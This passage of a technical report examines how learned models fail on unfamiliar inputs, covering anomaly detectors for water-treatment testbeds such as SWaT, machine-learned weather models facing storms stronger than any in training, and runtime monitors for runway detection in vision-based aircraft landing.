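- A pump stops, and the newest flow reading is off by 1. The score rises to (5 × 0.01 + 1) / 6 = 0.175, which correctly raises an alarm.
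- Warmer water shifts both sensors a little, and every error is 0.3. The score is 0.09, so there is an alarm although nothing is wrong.
- A failing sensor stays close to its usual values, and every error is 0.2. The score is 0.04, and there is no alarm.

Averaging also dilutes a fault that affects only one sensor. With 51 channels, one sensor that is off by 1 throughout the window adds only about 0.02 to the score. The alarm may then not sound until the disturbance spreads to other parts of the plant. This would fit Fung and colleagues' finding that detectors often flag an attack either immediately or long after it starts.

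A more careful score takes account of how large each error normally is. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use

e_t = ½ (r_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r_t − μ),

where r_t is the list of errors at time t, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the errors in normal operation. They call μ and Σ the reference. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each squared deviation by its normal variance. A deviation of 0.3 then contributes 4.5 for a sensor whose error usually varies by 0.1, but only 0.5 for one whose error usually varies by 0.3.

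### When normal operation changes

Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, tested whether SWaT's sensors behaved the same way in the training week and in the normal parts of the attack days. For each sensor, they compared the share of readings at or below each value in the two periods. A sensor could pass only if the largest gap between the shares was under 0.20. Only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors passed, compared with 69 of 84 on WADI, a water distribution testbed, and 30 of 31 on BATADAL, a simulated water network. Real equipment seems to drift more than simulated equipment, so a detector that works in simulation may work less well in a plant.

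The plant also entered new operating states. Only 53% of the combinations of pump and valve settings in SWaT's test recording had occurred in training, though some of the new ones may have come from the attacks. *DAICS* (2020) describes a harmless change in P-102, a backup pump that stayed in one state throughout training and then took on a second state during normal operation in the test period.

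Some of the apparent drift is an after-effect of the attacks. Turrin and colleagues observed that the plant stayed unstable long after an attack ended, while the labels had already gone back to "normal". An alarm in those hours counts as false, although an operator would probably want it. After-effects can't explain all the drift, because only 2 of 25 sensors passed when the researchers compared the 2015 training week with a 2017 recording that contains no attacks.

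Shi and colleagues measured how this affects alarms by applying the score above to the errors of five detectors, with the threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training data. Four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of SWaT's normal test readings, instead of the 1% expected from that threshold. At that rate, the alarm in a real plant would be on for about 19 hours a day. The fifth detector, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal data, flagged only 1.3%, so the effect of the same drift in the same plant can depend heavily on the detector.

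The difficulty also arises outside water treatment. Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, modelled an autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing. Simple detectors worked very well, but fluctuating environmental conditions caused significant problems.

One remedy, which Turrin and colleagues suggest considering, is to leave out the sensors that drift. This can make some faults harder to detect, depending on which sensors are removed. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) excluded two SWaT signals, AIT-201 and P-201. According to the dataset's list, the first measures salt in the water and the second is the pump that doses it, so a detector without them has little direct evidence of a salt dosing fault. Researchers can also identify drifting sensors by looking at the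 test period, but an operator training a detector has no such period to examine.

### Faults that look normal

The opposite failure comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate predictions of normal data but does not require inaccurate predictions of faults. In the overflow attack, 700 millimetres may well be an ordinary level for that tank. If so, the only evidence of the attack is that the reported level stays constant while water flows in and the pump is stopped. A network that mostly predicts each sensor from its own recent past would reproduce the false reading almost perfectly.

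GeCo had few false alarms, but it missed 31% of the readings taken during attacks on SWaT. Results vary even more between individual attacks. Shi and colleagues tested a detector called GDN on HAI, a dataset from another industrial testbed, and compared the readings from each of 50 attack periods with normal readings. Over all attacks, the area under the curve (the chance that an attack reading gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one) was 0.89. For the worst attack it was 0.25, so GDN usually scored readings from that attack as more normal than readings from normal operation.

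A better model of normal operation does not necessarily improve detection. Adding a small trainable module to GDN reduced its squared error on normal HAI data by 27%. But average precision, which summarises precision over all detection rates, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 with the reference recalculated for the improved model, and rose slightly to 0.593 with the old reference. This is awkward for the whole approach, because a developer without examples of faults can measure only how well the model fits normal data.

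### Point adjustment

Published scores often look much better than these results. The 2025 review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* lists two methods with F1 scores above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule, because point adjustment, a widely used rule, can give a high score to a detector that has learned nothing.

Under point adjustment, if the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, every reading in that attack counts as detected. The fluid handling study defends this rule by arguing that the number of readings above the threshold matters little in a power plant, as long as the system catches the anomaly. This fairly describes what operators need, since one timely alarm may be enough.

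But under this rule, one flag during a long attack can make thousands of readings count as correctly detected, while a false flag counts as only one error. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) describes a detector that finds 20% of the anomalous readings and whose F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85 after adjustment.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) tested a detector that gives every reading a random score. With point adjustment, it beat the study's best trained detector on both SWaT and WADI. On WADI it reached an F1 of 0.96 while flagging only 0.17% of readings. At one reading a second, a detector that randomly flags 0.17% of readings has a 64% chance of flagging at least one reading during a ten-minute attack, and a 95% chance during a half-hour attack. If attacks make up 6% of the recording and the detector flags at least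 one reading in nearly all of them, its precision after point adjustment is about 97%.

*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a similar 2022 result, in which random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment. A high adjusted score is therefore no evidence of whether a detector works.

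Several replacements keep the reasonable part of the idea. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes variants that give credit only if the alarm comes soon after the attack begins, or if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack. For cases where one warning is enough, the paper recommends a composite score that counts detections per attack but false alarms per reading.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested replacement scoring rules with random detectors on six benchmarks. None was easy to fool with a single random run. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, some rules failed quickly. Under affiliation-F1, three runs were enough to get near-competitive scores on a quarter of the series. Rules based on precision and detection rate mostly held up. Researchers who try many settings and publish the best one gain a similar advantage, usually without meaning to.

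Choosing the threshold on the test data can also inflate a detector's score. *Position* (2024) calls point adjustment flawed, but its own F1 scores use the threshold that works best on the test data. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand. When Kim and colleagues set it using validation data from normal operation, a detector without adaptation had an F1 of only about 0.29 on SWaT.

### Updating the detector

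The usual response to drift is to keep relearning what is normal, either by periodically retraining the network or by automatically updating parts of the system while it runs. Shi and colleagues tried two automatic updates on SWaT that leave the network unchanged. One resets only the threshold, using the scores from a recent 12-hour window. The other also recalculates the reference every hour from a 12-hour window that ends one hour earlier. To avoid learning from an attack, it pauses these recalculations for up to 24 hours if more than 20% of the last hour's readings had unusually high scores.

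The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, both as a percentage of readings.

| Detector | No updates | Threshold updated | Reference and threshold updated, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93 / 80 | 16 / 10 | 35 / 1 |
| FuSAGNet | 95 / 79 | 20 / 2 | 71 / 1 |
| TranAD | 93 / 78 | 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| NSIBF | 94 / 80 | 71 / 3 | 40 / 5 |
| GeCo | 69 / 1 | 16 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

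Updating nearly eliminated the false alarms. For FuSAGNet and NSIBF, one of the two updates also kept the detection rate at about 71%, which is an improvement over an alarm that is almost always on. For TranAD and GeCo, updating also removed most of the detections. GeCo had no drift problem before updating, but its detection rate fell from 69% to 5%.

Much of the damage comes from one ten-hour attack in the recording. By the end of the attack, nine of the twelve hours in the window are attack data, so the system largely treats the attack as normal. The guard prevented this for FuSAGNet but not for TranAD or GeCo.

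It may be better to update only when the reference is clearly out of date. Shi and colleagues updated only if the typical score over a whole recording was more than ten times the score expected in normal operation. Across five detectors and three datasets, the average area under the curve was 0.809 with this check, 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 with updates on every recording. But the check needs the complete recording, which an operator doesn't have in advance. It also did poorly on recordings of process faults from a chemical distillation plant. Of the 17 recordings that exceeded the tenfold threshold, updating helped in five and did harm in eight.

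Other methods update the network itself. Kim and colleagues train a small add-on module mainly on probable false alarms, which they identify as flagged windows that resemble high-scoring windows from the normal validation data. With the strictest threshold, F1 on SWaT rose from 0.29 to 0.75. However, a real fault that resembles an earlier false alarm would also end up in the training data.

Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested whether better data selection would solve the problem, or whether learning from faults by mistake was only part of it. They used the benchmark's labels to update an autoencoder only on normal readings, which no operator could do. Across 180 combinations of dataset, training settings and random seed, detection clearly improved in 90, compared with 27 when the system had to guess which readings were normal. On SWaT, perfect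 selection raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 12 percentage points on average.

So selection matters, but in half of the combinations even perfect selection gave no clear gain. The updates always reduced the error on the normal readings they used, yet detection got worse in 75 of the 180 results. An update that lowers error on normal data can also lower it on faults. The 180 results come from only nine datasets, so the exact proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

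A slowly developing fault is harder for these methods to detect than a ten-hour attack. Suppose a level sensor's error grows by 0.01 units an hour. A 12-hour window that ended an hour ago has its midpoint seven hours back, so the detector registers a deviation of only about 0.07 units from the updated reference, even after six weeks, when the sensor is off by 10 units. The scores never rise, so the guard never pauses the updates. Perfect labels would not help much unless someone had already decided when the drift became a fault.

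SWaT can't show how often this would happen, because its four days of attacks contain no fault that develops over weeks. An operator can limit the danger by keeping the original reference alongside the updated one. In the example, the original would show the full deviation of 10. It would also show every harmless change since training, such as a new pump or a different season, so an engineer would have to find out whether a deviation was a fault or a harmless change before accepting it as normal.

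## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Before a storm, grid operators position repair crews, dam operators lower reservoirs, ports send ships out to sea and local governments order evacuations. They act on a forecast days before there is any damage to inspect, so a forecast that is too mild can do as much harm as a missed structural crack. In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, a desert city poorly prepared for heavy rain. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports five deaths and about $3 billion in insured losses from the storm.

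Learned models now produce some of the best weather forecasts. But the most damaging storms are rare, and the worst may be unlike any in the training data. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

Both kinds of weather model start from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere and advance it in steps. A physical model, such as that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), divides the air into cells and solves equations for its motion, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network. FourCastNet, an early example, uses 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a global grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. Its step is

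x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where x(t) is the state at time t, M is the network and θ stands for the internal numbers set in training. For a five-day forecast, the program applies the network twenty times, each time to its own previous output.

Neural weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physical model. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical model. But they learn the relationships between wind, heat and pressure only from past weather, and these may not hold for a storm stronger than any in the data, while the laws of motion in a physical model still apply.

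### Retraining without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and tested the model on storms of that strength. They measured the strength of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon) by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, pressures below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly correspond to Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5.

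The researchers prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the network on each, 25 models in all.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of samples, none with strong storms | About the same as the full set |
| No strong storms | The 25% of samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Typically barely below 980 hPa |
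| None in the western Pacific | Samples with strong storms there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms |
| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with strong storms there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms |

The test used the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5. For each storm, every model made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Models trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day, but the intensification they predicted slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa. They missed the storms' lowest pressures by about 10 hPa or more, which is nearly a quarter of the pressure drop at the Category 5 threshold. If the forecast started from a storm stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken.

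In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5 pressure, but about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Emergency managers relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have warned them that the forecast was unreliable.

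Models trained without strong storms predicted global weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the paths of Category 5 storms as accurately as the other models did. A developer comparing the 25 models on average error would therefore have had no reason to reject the five that failed.

The experiment is a harsher test than most real surprises because it removed three whole storm categories, while a new record usually exceeds the old one by less. It covers only one model and one kind of weather, because training each copy took about a week on four high-end processors. Still, the random set rules out the obvious alternative explanation, that the model had too little data.

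### Strong storms in another ocean

Deleting strong storms from one ocean did much less harm than deleting them everywhere. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms, models trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as models trained on all the data. The North Atlantic test was easier because only about 9% of the deleted samples came from there, and the models kept nearly all their other examples of strong storms.

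Every training set included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the Category 5 hurricanes, but these examples did not help the models forecast the hurricanes. Such winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes get theirs from condensing moisture, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

An operator cannot tell whether a storm is out-of-distribution by checking one variable against its historical range. A Category 5 hurricane in an ocean that has never had one may be in-distribution, because the training data includes similar storms from other oceans. A pressure that is common in North Atlantic winters may be out-of-distribution in a hurricane.

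The Dubai storm is a real example of local novelty. It brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Two learned models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. To test whether the forecast depended on those storms, Sun and colleagues continued GraphCast's training on data in which they had capped the rainfall of such storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30, although the winds and pressure pattern remained correct. They call learning from distant storms "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolating from weaker ones.

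The capping test is good evidence that GraphCast used rainfall from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the strong storms stayed in the training data with their rainfall totals falsely capped at 30 millimetres, which trained the model to predict no more than that for such storms. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so it had no clear advantage over GraphCast there.

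### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, testing three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave contributes many.

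Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models were better on wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three on heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the training maximum. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between two of them gives little assurance that a forecast is right.

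Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor extrapolation. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that much of it could arise because these models were trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of a 36°C high and a 30% chance of a 41°C high. Training on squared error rewards forecasting the average, 37.5°C, so even a perfect model of this type would not forecast a record. HRES is a single simulation, so it would end up near one of the two outcomes and would sometimes forecast a record.

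Wessel and colleagues compared two newer learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2 was also 24% better than the physical ensemble at forecasting records three days ahead, as measured by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16% of heat records, but its probabilities were still worse than those of the learned models.

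The newer results answer much of the criticism, though perhaps not all of it. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their usual variation, which should help a model whose forecasts are merely muted. HRES still identified records better than GraphCast. The newer results also depend on which reconstruction of the weather they are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Scored against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost much of their advantage over the physical ensemble. They beat it again at 5,778 weather stations, although 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every one of their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble.

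Most of these records are also unprecedented only for one place and month. A record January temperature in Spain would be ordinary there in May, so a model has plenty of similar temperatures to learn from. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a weakness in extrapolation, but they found that any such weakness did not make the learned ensembles worse than the physical one at forecasting record heat.

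### The 2026 hurricane season

The best learned model has an excellent average record. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had forecast the paths of Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific storms better than any other public model. It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) shows that the model was also ahead of the official Atlantic forecast at nearly every lead time in 2025.

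Hurricane Isaias followed in October. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast a landfall in the Florida Panhandle. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, adds that DeepMind's model had indicated a possible cyclone a week before Isaias formed.

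These successes are compatible with the failures in the removal experiment. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and those winds can be ordinary even when the storm is unusually strong, so the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms still got the paths right. Good forecasts of a storm's path are therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast unprecedented strength. Accuracy averaged over the globe is even weaker evidence, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation, a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

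DeepMind's advantage was smaller on intensity, where it only matched the official forecasts in 2026. The best performer was HCCA, a blend that corrects each model for its biases. Lowry writes that ECMWF's learned model had been worse at predicting intensity than historical averages. In August, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that forecasters prefer.

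Errors in forecasting a storm's intensity leave less time to prepare. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours off Mexico's Pacific coast. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that models have little detailed data on how storms intensify, because this often happens over open ocean, where direct measurements are sparse. A coarse grid also blurs the small core where winds are strongest. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physical ensemble did, but its peak winds were too weak and further from the reference than the ensemble's.

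DeepMind addressed this by adding better data on storms. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a model on global weather and expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones, including their peak winds. Its intensity forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US physical model. It also better predicted rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day. Correct warnings as a fraction of all correct warnings, false alarms and misses rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5.

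Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. The results do challenge it for the kinds of extremes that the records contain. Hurricane Melissa in 2025 had winds of about 185 miles per hour, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the hurricane center forecast Category 5 from the moment Melissa became a hurricane, and credited DeepMind's model with increasing its confidence. This was an impressive forecast of a very rare storm, but stronger storms were already on record, including Hurricane Patricia, which reached about 215 miles per hour in 2015.

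Newer models now forecast record heat better than physical models, at least in one year's data, and also do better on the intensity of storms within the historical range. Whether they could forecast a hurricane stronger than any in their training data is unknown, because none of these studies retrained a newer model without the strongest storms. DeepMind could do this by removing Category 5 storms from both the weather data and the cyclone records, since either one would give the model information about them.

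### Physical models as an independent check

Forecasters at the hurricane center blend the best learned and physical models, and in 2026 they added DeepMind's model to some of their standard blends. Using past storms, Alet and colleagues estimated that adding their model improved a blend of existing track models by 28% on average and the intensity blend by 6%. At long lead times, the existing intensity blend was better than the learned model alone. The learned model is a useful addition because its errors were often less correlated with those of physical models than the physical models' errors were with each other.

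Blending works less well for an unprecedented storm, because the weights come from past storms. If a blend gives 70% of the weight to a learned model that forecasts peak winds of 150 miles per hour, and 30% to a physical model that forecasts 200, the result is 165. Anyone who receives only that number cannot tell that the two forecasts differ. That difference is the most important thing to know if the learned model has never been trained on winds above 160.

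An operator could have a forecaster separately review the intensity forecast whenever a physical model forecasts a storm stronger than any similar storm in the learned model's training data. This would detect out-of-distribution cases without relying on the learned model to identify them. It would sometimes raise false alarms, since physical models forecast some extreme storms that never happen.

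Human forecasters can then look at evidence that neither model's output contains. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's structure. They also keep the forecast steady when a model's prediction changes sharply from one run to the next, as DeepMind's did for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September. A steady forecast makes evacuations easier to plan, but too much caution about sudden changes could delay the response to a real change in the storm.

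There is reason to believe a physical model's forecast of an unprecedented storm, because the forecast follows from equations that also hold for familiar weather. It can still be wrong, since the model has to approximate processes smaller than its grid cells. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, though much less than the learned models did. Physical models are not a fully independent check on learned models, which train on data made with a physical model and usually start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. An error in that estimate can cause errors in both kinds of forecast. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model in parallel.

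Physical models can also supply some of the missing training examples. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) proposes using them to generate detailed data on extreme weather for learned models. In a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), members of the team behind the removal experiment describe a feedback loop between learned and physical models. A fast learned model would pick out simulations that seem to be heading towards a rare event, a physical model would run them in full, and the resulting storms would be used in the learned model's next round of training.

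In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Engineers and emergency planners could use a simulated storm like this to test the defences of a port or power grid before a real one occurs. But the simulation is only as realistic as the model that produced it, and there is no observed storm of that kind to compare it with.

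## Runway detection for aircraft: monitors that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs

In vision-based landing, a neural network finds the runway in each camera image, and the system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. There is about a minute to catch errors during a landing, so software has to check each image as it arrives. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network during use and can reject its output.

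In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on runway detection. They scored each monitor by how many wrong answers it stopped and how many correct answers it discarded, which is closer to what an operator needs than a count of the unfamiliar images it recognised.

### Three monitors for one camera

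The study used only the images rendered from Google Earth in LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. The operational design domain was a clear day, a marked runway in full view and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". An aircraft in the cone is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and approaches on a path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, at most 4 degrees to either side. The cone also limits how far the aircraft can tilt and turn. Of the 12,212 training images, 64% met these limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then tuned a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

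The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors, are within the limits of the cone. It consists of simple rules, so engineers can verify it. It could not check the weather, because LARD does not record weather conditions.

The OOD monitor measures four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Without using the network, it rejects the picture if any of these values is in the extreme range for the training images, for example the outermost 1%.

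The scope monitor checks the network's raw scores for each runway the network reports. It rejects scores that fall outside the boxes enclosing the scores of correct detections on the training data. The monitor is named after the "model scope", the set of inputs on which the model is right.

### What the monitors gained

An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A reported outline had to overlap the true one with an IoU of at least 70%. The study then used three measures, each a share of all images:

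- safety gain: wrong answers that the monitor rejected
- residual hazard: wrong answers that it accepted
- availability cost: correct answers that it rejected

The last column of the table follows from these and gives the error rate among the answers the aircraft would use. All figures are percentages.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted answers that are wrong |
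|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Domain and scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors together stopped about half (48%) of the wrong answers and that their separate gains nearly added up, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have stopped 41% of the wrong answers. The gains of random monitors would also nearly add up, as long as they rejected different images.

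The network was wrong on 38% of the images the scope monitor rejected, compared with 20% of the whole set, so this monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The domain and OOD monitors were barely better than chance. However, the domain monitor is not meant to predict errors. Nobody has vouched for the network outside the cone, so rejecting an image from there is reasonable even when the network's answer is right.

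A second experiment degraded the test images with glare, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. For several of these, the OOD monitor let no wrong answers through, but only because it rejected nearly every image. With medium defocus blur it rejected all of them. In the thickest fog it rejected 95%, although the network was right on 71%. Fog is outside the stated conditions, so this is defensible, and Dario and colleagues argue that such conditions are rare enough for the rejections to be acceptable.

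Medium "frosted" blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, yet the OOD monitor rejected only 19% of images, the same share as on clean ones. Of the answers the monitor accepted, 41% were wrong. Presumably this blur changes the four measured properties very little.

The scope monitor did worst under the heaviest noise. The network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the correct ones. It probably missed so many wrong answers because it examines only reported runways, so it has nothing to reject when the network reports none. A landing system could catch these errors by rejecting any "no runway" answer inside the cone, where exactly one runway should be in view. Bridge inspection has no equivalent rule, because most pictures should show no crack.

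The study tested the monitors only on synthetic images that contained a runway, not on real camera images or images of a similar-looking road with no runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

### Novelty and error

The decision to count errors goes back to Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Write f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one. The model's scope is then

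D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

An ideal monitor rejects every input outside D_f, the set of inputs the model handles correctly. An ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead rejects every input from outside the training distribution. The two can disagree, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly or get a familiar one wrong.

It is often unclear when an input becomes out-of-distribution (OOD). When Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear step at which the pictures became OOD. A detector that rejected all the pictures from the first step would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

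The study then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels, in 54 combinations of dataset and network. In most tests with novel classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were degraded or deliberately manipulated.

Novel images made up a far larger share of those tests than they would in the field. For the earlier crack model, with its 2% error rate on familiar inputs and one new crack in 1,000, a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 5% of the errors. The detector might still be worth having, because the developer can measure the ordinary errors in advance and allow for them, but can't do so for errors on the new crack.

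Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test monitors on whether they catch the model's errors, and should include unfamiliar inputs in the test. This is sound advice, but it requires examples on which the model's errors are known, and none exist for a kind of input that nobody has encountered. An operator also gains little assurance from a monitor that accepts an unfamiliar input because the model was right about similar ones by luck.

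### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

Most detectors in the research literature calculate a score from the network itself, and four such scores are common. Let z_k be the raw score for class k, p_k the softmax probability for that class, and h the list of features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the raw scores.

- Highest class probability: max_k p_k. The detector rejects low values.
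- Energy: E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k). It rejects high values.
- Mahalanobis distance: min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of the features for class c and Σ is their covariance. It rejects high values.
- Nearest neighbours: the distance from h to the k-th closest training example. It rejects high values.

The energy score corrects one fault of softmax, which gave both concrete tiles in the earlier example 98%. Their energies are −5.02 and −1.02, so a threshold between them would reject the tile that matches neither class well.

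None of the four monitors helps if the network represents an unfamiliar object the same way as a familiar one. Suppose a simple network sorts pictures into "runway" and "countryside" using two features, the strength of long straight edges (h₁) and the contrast with the ground (h₂). Both features average 4 for runways, with a standard deviation of 1, and both average 0 for countryside. The raw score for "runway" is (h₁ + h₂)/2, and the raw score for "countryside" is 4 minus the runway score. The thresholds in the last row reject roughly 5% of real runways.

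| Picture | h₁, h₂ | Probability of "runway" | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical runway | 4, 4 | 98% | −4.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Row of greenhouses | 8, 0 | 98% | −4.02 | 32 | 3.5 |
| Motorway | 4.5, 3.5 | 98% | −4.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *Reject if* | | *below 84%* | *above −3.01* | *above 6* | *above 0.5* |

The network classifies all three pictures as runways. The greenhouses pass the probability and energy tests, but both distance tests flag them. The motorway passes all four tests. Changing the threshold would not help, because the motorway's features are closer to the average than those of about three quarters of real runways. A person would notice the cars, but the network's training did not require it to represent them.

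*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks in its guidance for monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation, and that only the last lacks an established method. The paper proposes examining the network's internal features more closely and discarding an answer if the features the network normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident answer that rests on something irrelevant, but it would probably accept the motorway, which has those features.

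### The wrong question

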